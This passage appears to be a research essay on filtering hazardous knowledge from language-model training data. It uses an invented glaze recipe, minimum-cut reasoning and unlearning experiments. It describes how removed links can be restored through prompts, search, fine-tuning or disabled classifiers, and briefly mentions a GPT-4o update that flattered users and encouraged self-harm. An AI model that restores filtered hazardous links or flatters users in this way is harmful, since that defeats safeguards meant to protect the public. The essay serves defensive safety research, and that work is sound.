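# Choosing which link of a hazardous knowledge chain to remove from training data

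## What it means to filter one link of a chain

Training-data filtering removes documents or passages from a language model's training text before training begins. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and most of what it can state about the world comes from its training text. Developers filter out duplicates, pornography and personal data, among other things. In 2025 two research groups also published filters meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, one about biological threats and the other about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

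A dangerous procedure is usually a chain of facts and steps that together are enough to carry it out. Each fact or step is a link. A developer can remove one link from the training text, several links, or every document on the subject. Few people have argued about which of these to choose, so the case for each rests partly on work done for other reasons and partly on inference.

### How a fact gets into a model

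Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this stage as taking weeks or months and using billions or trillions of examples. At each point in a text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, to make the actual next token more likely.

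A single document rarely teaches a model much. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the pre-training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them afterwards. Each exposure produced a tiny update, which faded unless the fact appeared again. Repeating a fact in the same words also teaches it poorly, since later recall depends on training with several phrasings of it.

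How often a fact appears in the training data is a fair guide to whether the model will recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six snapshots of OLMo, an open model, from different points in its training, and finds a roughly linear relation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall. Going from 30 mentions to 300 therefore helps about as much as going from 300 to 3,000. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks how models learn and forget facts over training, counts mentions of the person or thing concerned because matching strings of text gives a worse estimate of how often a fact appears. A filter that matches strings is also less reliable at finding the fact, for the same reason.

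### What a filter does to the text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of such a filter. The team wanted a model with little biothreat proxy knowledge. Proxy knowledge is harmless knowledge that researchers test in place of dangerous knowledge, because the two tend to go together.

The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* starts with a list of keywords that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to the blog post that accompanies the paper. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the training data. The rest can go on to a classifier, a small model that the team trained on labelled examples to distinguish text on the target subject from ordinary biology and from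 everything else. The classifier scores each document, and the filter removes any that score above a set threshold. The developer then trains the model from scratch on what is left.

The keyword stage takes very little compute but is crude, because "pathogen" appears in both laboratory protocols and advice about washing your hands. The classifier is meant to keep such advice in the training data. The keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents from the data for the final phase of training, while the list plus the classifier removed 4.96%. For the bulk of the pre-training text, the team used only the list, which removed 8.42%.

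In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic chose a classifier with no keyword stage before it. The classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. They also found that the classifier that did best on artificial test examples produced a worse filter when they added it as a second step on real training text, perhaps because real documents look different from artificial ones.

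Filters can also remove pieces smaller than a whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) label individual tokens, then either let the model read the unwanted ones without learning to predict them or replace them with a blank marker. This is useful for removing a single link, which may take up only one sentence in a long and otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, still learned some basic French from the odd phrases scattered through them.

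### The glaze

The example throughout is an invented recipe with made-up numbers. A guild of potters makes a glaze that outsiders have never managed to copy. A developer is about to train a model and has agreed to keep the recipe out of it. The recipe has four links, and the glaze fails if any one is missing.

| Link | Training documents that contain it |
|---|---|
| The mineral | 2,000 |
| Its purification | 6,000 |
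| The additive | 30 |
| The firing schedule | 400 |

If no document contains two links, the chain is spread across 8,430 documents. The developer could remove all of them, or go further and remove everything about glazes and kilns. Or it could remove only 30 documents on the additive.

Filtering only one link is attractive because it leaves more useful knowledge in the model. When Chen and colleagues set their filter too aggressively, the model mainly lost ordinary chemistry and biology. A model that has never read about kilns can't help a potter with a cracked bowl, and the guild never asked to remove text about kilns. If the glaze is impossible without the additive, removing text about the additive ought to be enough. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe a related idea, "bottleneck capabilities", which are the capabilities that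 most directly determine whether a harm can happen. They use the idea to assess models and do not propose using it to filter data.

Nobody seems to have publicly filtered out a single chosen link of a hazardous knowledge chain. The published filters found so far remove whole subjects. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biothreat knowledge, Chen and colleagues filtered out information about weapons of mass destruction, and Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford's method is precise about which text it removes, but it still targets a whole field. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's working filter that removes broad categories such as sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. Even an individual harm is a larger target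 than a link. Some companies may filter more narrowly without disclosing it. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that the model providers who reported filtering for safety did not describe their methods or say how much they removed.

Narrow filters may also be less effective than broad ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the studies to date in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and conclude that filtering whole domains of science or engineering seems to build durable safeguards, but filtering more niche scientific topics does not.

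### How the gap closes again

Suppose the 30 documents are removed from the training data. The remaining data has no text on the additive, but the model still learns about the mineral, the purification and the firing schedule. If somebody asks it for the glaze, it can still complete the chain if it gets the information about the additive from another source.

A model might infer the missing link from adjacent facts that remain in the training text. For a glaze, these could include what similar additives do in other glazes and which of them would survive the firing schedule. Combining known facts to reach an unstated one is called composition, and models are uneven at it. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found that models which recalled single facts with 97% accuracy still failed to combine two when they had to answer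 in one step. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a test without reasoning probably understates what they can infer. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved.

Many models now come with a search tool, so the model might look up the additive on the web, which the filter doesn't affect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could find the information directly, in which case the model adds little. That is true if the person knows what to search for, but a potter who has never heard of the additive may not. The model could supply the right question even when it lacks the answer.

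A user might also supply the missing link in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous-subject knowledge when the prompt contained it. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large models on questions that required joining two facts, with reasoning switched off. The models answered every question correctly when both facts were in the prompt, but only 37–64% when both were in memory, although they knew each fact separately. The study did not test one fact in the prompt and the other in memory, which is the situation when a user supplies one link, so its results are only suggestive here.

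### Five answers

A developer who accepts all this has to choose the link that is least likely to come back, and "least likely" depends on which way back seems most worrying. There are four criteria for choosing a link, and a fifth view on which no single link is enough:

- Remove the link that is rarest in the training data, since there is least of it to find and least to lose.
- Remove the link that is hardest to infer, so that the model cannot rebuild it from adjacent facts.
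- Remove the link that is hardest to find in public, so that neither the model nor its user can get it by searching.
- Remove the link that is easiest to catch when a user supplies it, so that an input classifier (a program that reads users' requests and flags or blocks dangerous ones) has something distinctive to look for.
- Remove the whole subject, because a model that knows everything else about it is too well placed to fill any one gap.

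These can point to different links. The document counts tell the guild which link is rarest, the additive, and nothing about the other criteria.

Developers' own rules partly support the emphasis on public sources. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction only if its help goes materially beyond "what is available through public tools or research". Tse and colleagues similarly argue that a model adds little danger if it merely reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Both standards are for judging a finished model, and neither document concludes that a developer should therefore filter whatever is hardest to find.

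### Rare, hard to find, and unwritten

Even the rarest link in a training set may be easy to find with a search, because the set is a cleaned sample of text from a particular period. One of the 30 documents on the additive could be a museum page that comes up first for anyone who types in the guild's name. Cleaning makes frequency an even worse guide to ease of search, because developers usually remove duplicates, so a page that a thousand websites have copied may count only once.

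A link can also be common in the training data but hard for a person to find. The purification appears in 6,000 documents, but perhaps they are all about ore processing and none mentions pottery. A model trained on them has the link. A person could find it easily with the right search query, but might never think to try it.

Potters know some things only by practice. The 400 documents on the firing schedule may all give the temperatures but leave out how the kiln should look when it is time to stop, because the people who can tell have never managed to put it into words. There is no text to filter for this knowledge, and a model that learns from text would not have acquired it anyway, though a count of documents would make it look like the rarest link. Its absence from the text may well be what protects the glaze, but the developer should not credit the filter with removing it.

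### Hosted and open-weight models

How much each criterion matters depends on how the developer releases the model. People use a hosted model through its developer's own service, so the developer can check every request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists and officials, describes an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download from the internet. They can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer never sees the requests.

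On a hosted model, an input classifier can flag a prompt in which the user supplies the missing additive. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear topics with the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and tested whether it correctly labelled hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign. A hosted service can also make exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use knowledge out of the model and give trusted users access to it through a separate database, so the guild's own members could still get help with their glaze.

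A developer can publish an input classifier alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues note that a user can trivially disable it. Ease of detection is therefore little reason to choose a link for such a model, unless someone else is screening for it. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text they choose. This is a serious way to restore a whole subject, though the user has to collect a lot of text. It matters less for a single link, because anyone who has the text about the additive already has the missing information and could put it in the prompt. The two kinds of release are not completely distinct, since some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which Tse and colleagues warn can override a model's safeguards.

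Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open release. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which nobody can withdraw. If the guild's developer picks the wrong link for a hosted model, it can still add a check on requests or withdraw the model. With open weights, it has to choose correctly before release, and downloaded copies will stay the same as search tools and users' own knowledge change.

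## What makes a step a chokepoint: necessary steps, alternative routes and minimum cuts

Only one set of links, or route, is enough to make the potters' glaze, and it includes all four links. Removing any one of them breaks the chain, provided nothing restores that link. The developer can therefore remove whichever link is least useful for other purposes.

Many procedures can be completed by more than one route. A baker with no buttermilk can sour ordinary milk with lemon juice, so a model that had never read about buttermilk could still help with the cake. To block such a procedure, the developer has to break every route. Removing a link that lies on only one route achieves little, however rare or obscure the link is, because people can use another route.

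A cut is a set of links whose removal breaks every route. If the routes are the sets of links R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ, a set C is a cut when it shares at least one link with each of them. Let c(x) be the amount of useful knowledge the model loses when link x is removed. The total loss for a cut is the sum of c(x) over its links, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total.

A chokepoint is more strictly defined as a step that every practical route must pass and that somebody can control without unacceptable drawbacks. It is therefore a cut of one link. If two practical routes share no link, the procedure has no chokepoint and the developer must remove at least two links.

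### When the shared link is the wrong one

Suppose the guild also makes a blue glaze, and outsiders could copy it in three ways. They could combine a base powder (p) with one additive (q), combine the same powder with a different additive (r), or use a pigment (s) in a special kiln (t). The routes are {p, q}, {p, r} and {s, t}. Removing link p would also remove 5,000 useful documents from the training data. The loss would be 1,000 for q, 1,000 for r, 2,000 for s and 4,000 for t.

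The powder looks like the obvious target, since it is the only link on two routes. But there are four ways to break all three routes without removing more links than necessary:

| Cut | Number of links | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {p, s} | 2 | 7 |
| {p, t} | 2 | 9 |
| {q, r, s} | 3 | 4 |
| {q, r, t} | 3 | 6 |

A developer who wants to remove as few links as possible would choose {p, s}, which has a total weight of 7. The minimum cut, {q, r, s}, has one more link but a total weight of only 4. It keeps the powder link and removes the links for both additives that go with the powder. Removing the powder link instead would make sense only if its weight were less than the additive links' combined weight of 2. I suspect this pattern is common, because a link that many routes share is often general knowledge with plenty of harmless uses.

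Removing the shared link can still be worth the greater loss, partly because filters miss things and a larger cut has more removals that can fail. If each removal has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, then removing {p, s} breaks all three routes 81% of the time, while removing {q, r, s} does so only 73% of the time.

The developer's list of routes may also be incomplete. Suppose a third additive, u, also works with the powder, but nobody at the guild has thought of it. The cut {p, s} breaks the route {p, u} by accident, whereas {q, r, s} leaves it open. A minimum-cost cut is especially likely to miss unlisted routes because it removes only what is needed to break the listed ones. If the unlisted routes resemble the listed ones, they probably run through the same shared links.

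Removing several links may also take out fewer documents than the sum of their separate counts, because a single document can contain several links. If the two additives always appear in the same thousand documents, removing both takes out 1,000 documents instead of 2,000, and the minimum cut takes out 3,000. A developer would need to estimate the number of documents for whole sets of links, which is more work than estimating it for one link at a time.

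### Steps of unequal difficulty

So far this section has treated each link as either present or absent, but people attempting a procedure have some chance of completing each step. Risk analysts often multiply such chances together. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, for example, estimates the expected annual harm from cyberattacks as the frequency of attacks times the probability that an attack succeeds times the harm from each success.

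When the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, halving any one of them halves the total. For example, a potter with a 50% chance at each of four steps has a 6.25% chance overall, and halving her chance at any one step lowers that to 3.125%. A developer who thought about links this way would compare them only by the drawbacks of removing each one.

The choice of step does matter in the model of deliberate biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020). An attacker has to pass N steps. The chance of passing each one rises with the attacker's resources along an S-shaped curve, staying near zero at first, climbing steeply around some level and flattening out near certainty. Resources follow a power law, so a few actors have a great deal and most have very little. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits the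 actors.

A common S-shaped curve shows why. Let the chance of passing a step be 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − d))), where x is the potter's resources and d is the step's difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that the potter has resources of 6, and the difficulties are 2 for the mineral, 3 for the purification, 4 for the firing and 8 for the additive. She has at least a 98% chance of passing each of the three easier steps but only a 1.8% chance at the additive, so her overall chance is also about 1.8%.

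If the purification becomes one unit harder, her overall chance falls only from 1.76% to 1.73%. If the additive becomes one unit harder, it falls to 0.24%. Because her overall chance is a product, halving her chance at the purification would still halve it. But that would require making the purification three units harder, while making the additive about a third of a unit harder has the same effect.

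The number of necessary steps also affects who is most likely to carry out an attack. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the likely perpetrator of an attack is someone with a lot of resources, even though people with few resources are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, the less powerful actors can quickly become the likelier source.

Another invented example shows how quickly the ratio of successful amateurs to successful experts changes with the number of steps. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and one expert attempt the chain, and an amateur passes each step 10% of the time and an expert 90% of the time. With four steps, we should expect 0.1 successful amateurs and 0.66 successful experts. With three steps, we should expect 1 and 0.73, and with one step, 100 and 0.9.

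My inference is that this also applies to filtering a language model's training data. If a model can guide an amateur through three of the four steps, the amateur faces something closer to a one-step problem. How much filtering helps then depends on how hard the remaining step is for an amateur without help.

The best text to remove is about the step where the model's help would have made the most difference, which may or may not be the hardest step. Filtering withholds help from people but doesn't create a new obstacle, so it is wasted on a step that is hard for reasons no document can fix.

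### Facts that can be worked out again

The routes in the blue glaze example were simple because each link was a fact you either had or lacked. In a real body of text, a reader may be able to infer a missing link from related facts, and infer those facts from others.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give this problem an exact form. They study unlearning, which means changing an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. They write each fact as two objects and a relation between them, and connect the facts with rules. If Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband and Wyatt Ross's father, for instance, then one of their rules makes Wyatt Camila's child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

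The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything you can derive from it by repeatedly applying a set of rules R. Suppose a model starts with the facts K, and an unlearning method removes the facts U. Wu and colleagues call a target fact k deeply unlearned if it lies outside the deductive closure of the remaining facts, written k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R). They call the unlearning superficial if k is gone but the remaining facts still imply it.

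This definition applies even if the model reasons badly. If the model can't combine the two facts about Xavier, a person can still get both facts from it and make the deduction themselves. That seems the right standard for a dangerous chain, at least when the user is competent. It is stricter than the standard used in experiments on composition, which measure what the model infers unaided.

In their terms, a minimal set is one whose removal deeply unlearns the target when removing only part of it would not. A target can have many minimal sets. All four cuts of the blue glaze are minimal, including {p, t}, which costs more than twice as much as {q, r, s}. So a minimal cut can cost much more than the cheapest one.

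Wu and colleagues use a random search to find minimal sets. For each combination of facts that implies the target, their algorithm picks one fact to remove. The remaining facts might still imply that fact, so the algorithm repeats the process for it. At the end, it puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. For more than half of the facts in their test data, the search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

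They use random search because exactly finding the minimal set that best matches what an unlearning method has removed can be NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Finding a minimum cut is also NP-hard in general if a route can be any set of facts. You can check every possible cut by hand for a recipe with four links, but for a whole scientific field you would probably have to settle for a good cut without knowing whether it was the best one.

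To test existing unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and 48 rules about families. They trained four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to make them forget 55 family relationships, one at a time. They measured how much of a minimal set each of four methods removed (recall) and how many of the other facts remained (accuracy).

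No method averaged 80% on both recall and accuracy. Among the runs with at least 80% recall, the best average accuracy for any method and model was 77%, so deeply unlearning one fact meant losing nearly a quarter of the others. Forgetting only the target fact was much easier. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make a given text less likely, did this without a significant loss of accuracy.

The damage was also concentrated near the target. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The task is difficult partly because deeply unlearning a single fact in this data can mean removing more than ten. But the methods also removed many facts that were not in any minimal set.

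### Cutting the routes in a trained model

Wu and colleagues gave each method only the target fact and checked whether enough of the supporting facts disappeared with it. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) choose which supporting facts to remove. Their method, DUMIC, looks for the ways a model could reconstruct a target fact, computes a minimum-cost cut and then unlearns the target and the cut together. Their paper is probably the closest published test of choosing links in this way.

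The search starts from one end of the target fact. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, the program prompts the model for facts about Ron and collects the names in its answer. It gets more names from the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words, including words that do not appear in the answer. For each name, the program prompts the model for the relation, if any, between that name and Ron. It then repeats the process from each new name until it reaches Ginny or the path reaches its maximum length.

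Many of these paths connect the two people without showing that they are siblings. The program therefore uses a language model to check whether the facts on each path support the target, and discards the path if they don't. It also gives the original model a multiple-choice question about each fact, with "Unknown" as an option, to check that the model has learned it. The facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father would together form one valid path.

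The program then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and finds the set with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path. This is quick because each route is a path through a network of facts, and computer scientists have had efficient ways to find a minimum cut in a network since the 1950s. The problem is hard when the routes don't have this structure.

A model's confidence in a fact is a convenient measure of what is lost by removing it, but a developer choosing what to filter would want to measure how useful the fact is. A model can assign high confidence to a fact that nobody needs and low confidence to one that would be useful to a doctor. Using confidence favours cutting facts the model has only partly learned. This keeps the model's answers stable, but that stability may have little to do with how useful the answers are.

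Wang and colleagues tested the method on two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets. They compared three lists of facts to unlearn: the targets alone, the targets plus the minimum cuts, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search found. For Qwen, the lists contained 100, 236 and 616 facts, and the lists for Gemma were about the same size.

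They scored forgetting separately for each path. A path scores 1 if the model now gets at least one of the path's facts wrong. Otherwise, it scores the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. To measure how much nearby knowledge the model kept, they took 30 facts from the neighbourhood of each target, excluding the supporting facts, and counted how often the model still gave its original answer.

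They ran five unlearning algorithms, and the table gives the results for two of them, gradient ascent and a version of negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to the original model, and this version also trains on facts to keep. Each cell gives the forgetting score first, then the nearby knowledge kept.

| Model and algorithm | Targets only | Targets and minimum cut | Targets and all supporting facts |
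|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.999 / 0.196 |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the forgetting with less than two-fifths as many facts. How much nearby knowledge it preserved depended heavily on the algorithm. With NPO, the model kept 89% of its nearby answers, compared with 61% after unlearning every supporting fact. With gradient ascent, the figures were 75% and 71%, a difference that hardly justifies computing a cut.

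The results for Gemma are harder to interpret. Unlearning every supporting fact with gradient ascent gave a perfect forgetting score, but the model lost all of its nearby knowledge and scored zero on a test of general reasoning. The forgetting score is therefore not evidence that the method removed those facts selectively. Unlearning the cut avoided this damage but left many more paths intact than on Qwen.

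One reason may be that the search missed more of the paths on Gemma. It found 1,376 valid paths, while Wang and colleagues found 2,794 using a map of the relationships they built from the books. Without the Jacobian lens, the search would have found only 828. On Qwen, the search found 2,618 paths and the map 3,197. Missing paths is the same problem as the unlisted additive, but here someone has roughly measured it.

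Some of the improvement also came from training on more examples. Wang and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with the targets-only list expanded to 236 examples, the same number as the list with the cuts. With gradient ascent, the expansion alone raised the forgetting score from 0.799 to 0.871, and choosing the supporting facts by a cut raised it to 0.926, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the extra examples. The cut still scored higher on forgetting than the expanded list with all five algorithms, by 0.033 to 0.167, but it always preserved less nearby knowledge.

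The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. Averaged over the five algorithms on Qwen, the forgetting score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The worst algorithm's score fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well, in which case better searching would help. A hazardous subject could easily involve more than 200 facts, but the experiment did not test whether the decline continues beyond that number.

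This evidence comes from unlearning facts from a novel in models that had already learned them, not from filtering before training. A filtered model never sees the removed text, so it might not have the half-suppressed knowledge that unlearning can leave behind. But a filter has to find every document that conveys a link, while an unlearning algorithm can work from a short list of sentences. The forgetting score is based on questions about the supporting facts, so a high score suggests that the known paths are broken but doesn't show that the model fails when asked to work out the target.

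The search might be more useful to a developer than the unlearning. It took 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma, so a developer could run it on an existing model to list the routes to a dangerous fact, then use that list to filter the next model's training data. As far as I can tell, nobody has tried this, and the search would need adapting because "Arthur is Ron's father" is much simpler than an instruction for firing a kiln.

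### Inference channels in databases

Database researchers worked on a similar problem in the early 1990s. In a multilevel database, every piece of data has a security classification and every user has a clearance. *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading* (Stickel, 1994) defines an inference channel as a way for a user with low clearance to infer highly classified data from data with a low classification. Raising the classification of some of the low-level data closes the channel, but it also takes useful information away from those users, so the aim is to close every channel while reclassifying as little as possible.

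Suppose the guild keeps a database in which everyone can see which potter uses which kiln, but only senior members can see which potter makes the secret glaze. If each kiln fires only one glaze and everyone knows which, anyone can work out who makes the secret glaze. To prevent this, the guild only has to hide one list, either the list of potters and kilns or the list of kilns and glazes.

The rule that a kiln determines a glaze is a functional dependency, meaning that a value in one database column fixes the value in another. Su (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, proved that blocking inferences from such dependencies with the least loss of information is NP-complete, so it is hard in the same way as the general problem of finding the cut that removes the least. The paper also gives an algorithm that closes all of these channels, so the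 difficulty is in keeping the loss to a minimum.

*Detection and elimination of inference channels in multilevel relational database systems* (Qian, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) describes DISSECT, a tool that looked for different sequences of relationships connecting the same two things, much as DUMIC looks for paths between Ron and Ginny. DISSECT could then consider all the channels together when choosing what to reclassify, instead of closing them one by one, because the least disruptive fix for one channel may leave the others open.

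Stickel's later paper turns the choice into a logic problem for an automated theorem prover. For the blue glaze, the conditions would be "remove p or q", "remove p or r" and "remove s or t". A standard procedure can find a selection that satisfies all three, and Stickel extended it to look for the selection with the lowest total cost. The hard part for a developer is getting a reliable list of routes and costs. A developer who had one could use the same method today.

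Even database administrators, who knew exactly what they had stored, had trouble listing all the routes. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that existing approaches concentrated on dependencies in the schema, the plan of a database's tables and columns, and that users could also exploit patterns in the data itself. For example, the schema might allow any kiln to fire any glaze, while the records show that kiln 7 has only ever fired one. A developer with trillions of words of training text has no such schema, so its list of routes will almost certainly have gaps.

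Reclassifying data also affects fewer people than filtering it. A senior guild member can still read a record that the guild has hidden from everyone else. If a developer filters a fact out of a model's training data, the model lacks it for every user, unless the developer builds separate access for trusted ones. An unnecessarily large cut therefore does more harm in a model, which is a reason to look for one that does little.

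### Materials and knowledge

Much of the intuition behind chokepoints comes from controlling materials. If all of the guild's mineral comes from one quarry, and the quarry agrees to sell only to members, outsiders can't get any. The agreement helps even if a few sacks reach outsiders, because each sack makes only one batch of glaze and the next outsider needs another sack. Export controls on equipment and the screening of DNA orders both benefit from the same need for each new customer to go to a supplier.

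Sharing a fact doesn't use it up. If one potter learns what the additive is and tells a friend, both know it, and either can post it online. A single copy of the fact therefore restores the link for everyone it reaches. Removing 99% of the web pages about the additive may stop nobody who knows how to search, whereas blocking 99% of the mineral supply might stop 99% of the batches.

There are also fewer mechanisms for controlling knowledge. Lewis and colleagues (2018) note in *Risk Analysis* that many nations presume scientific research should not be restricted or classified. A developer that removes a published fact from its training data usually acts alone, and the fact remains in libraries and on other people's websites.

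However, the effect of a surviving copy depends on where it is. If the filter misses one of the 30 documents on the additive, the model will probably still be unable to recall it, but the model can immediately use a single copy in the prompt. A training-data filter can therefore still work if it lets a little through.

The minimum-cost cut for the blue glaze looks much weaker if a user can supply one of the removed links. Suppose the developer has removed q, r and s, and a user mentions the additive q. The model still knows about the powder p, so the route {p, q} is open again. The cut {p, s} has the same weakness, since a user who supplies either link reopens at least one route. To require two facts from the user on every route, the developer would have to remove all five links, at a cost of 13 instead of 4. Minimum-cost cuts have a low cost partly because they leave every route one fact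 away from working.

Some links require skill as well as facts, though. *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Combating Terrorism Center's interview with the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, portrays laboratory work as a trade that people have historically learned through something like an apprenticeship, and points out that having a recipe for a soufflé does not mean you can bake one. Pasting in the firing temperatures doesn't restore the potters' sense of when to stop the kiln. That skill is more like the mineral, because each new potter has to acquire it afresh.

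## The case for removing the rarest link

In the potters' recipe, the rarest link is the additive, which appears in 30 training documents. One person could read all of them in an afternoon and check that each should be removed. Removing them would also take out little harmless text. If every document also held a page of useful pottery advice, removing the additive would lose 30 pages, compared with 6,000 for the purification.

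A better argument concerns the filter's mistakes. Suppose it misses 5% of the documents it should catch:

| Link | Documents | Documents left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The additive | 30 | 1.5 |
| The firing schedule | 400 | 20 |
| The mineral | 2,000 | 100 |
| The purification | 6,000 | 300 |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but it leaves 300 documents about the purification in the training data and only one or two about the additive. If misses are independent, there is a 21% chance that the filter removes every document on the additive. To leave only 1.5 documents on the purification, the filter would need a miss rate of 0.025%.

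The assumption that the filter misses each document independently is optimistic. If ten of the 30 documents use a nickname for the additive that the developer has never heard, the filter will probably miss all ten.

### How many mentions a model needs

The argument depends on models learning much less from one or two documents than from 300. The basic pattern was already known. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) credits Kandpal and colleagues with showing in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. Later experiments have counted mentions of each fact more carefully, or controlled the number of mentions.

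In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in a multiple-choice test, they counted the sentences that named both things the fact connects, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models correctly answered 26–33% of the questions about facts with fewer than about 1,000 such sentences, and 79–89% of those about facts with more.

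They also fitted a curve, in which the chance of a correct answer after x mentions is 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α. The exponent α is higher for models that learn from fewer mentions, and their best model scored 0.12. If each document in the glaze example counts as one mention, filtering lowers that model's chance of answering correctly about the additive from 42% to 21%, but about the purification only from 69% to 56%. The curve gives 12% for a fact with no mentions, because a model can sometimes guess correctly. Filtering therefore removes about two-thirds of what the model had gained from reading about the additive, but less than a quarter of what it had gained about the purification. The same miss rate can thus have very different effects, although these percentages come from tiny models and a multiple-choice test.

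In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of mentions directly by inserting biographies, test questions and other texts into ordinary training data between 0 and 256 times. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A single copy raised accuracy on some of the test questions. After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model got personal details right almost every time when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name.

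Someone who asks about the glaze additive may already know the mineral, the purification and the firing schedule, and can put all three in the prompt. A couple of surviving documents are probably more useful to that person than to a beginner who knows only the guild's name.

Timing also affects what a model memorises. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter made the model memorise more than spreading them evenly. *LMEnt* also concludes that frequency alone does not decide which facts a model learns. A developer who can check only some of the data should therefore focus on the data for the final phase. Some developers repeat or rephrase valuable documents, and they should filter first, because paraphrasing a missed page ten times turns one mention of the link into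 many.

### Recalling a link and combining it with others

To complete the glaze, the model has to use the additive together with the other links. Karmim and colleagues tested what a model needs to combine facts in this way in their June 2026 study of pre-training exposure. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. All the people had ordinary biographies in the training text, but only half also appeared in statements that combined facts, such as where somebody's friend was born.

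The researchers then fine-tuned the models on combined questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested them on everyone else. With the best mixture of training formats, the main model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the remaining exposed people. For people who had never appeared in a combined statement, it answered about 1% correctly, although it could recall most of their individual facts. It failed on three-step questions for both groups.

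In the basic run, which had no combined statements, the model was trained on the biographies more than 600 times and still scored about 1% on two-step questions. Larger versions, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better.

This gives some support to removing a rare link, because a link in only 30 documents has few chances to appear beside another link. It also suggests that the developer would do better to count the documents where the link appears beside another. If five of the 30 documents discuss the additive together with the firing schedule, those five may matter more than the other 25. But the study varied exposure to combinations rather than the frequency of each fact, so it does not show how many mentions are enough. The models also had to answer without written reasoning.

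### Whether larger models need fewer mentions

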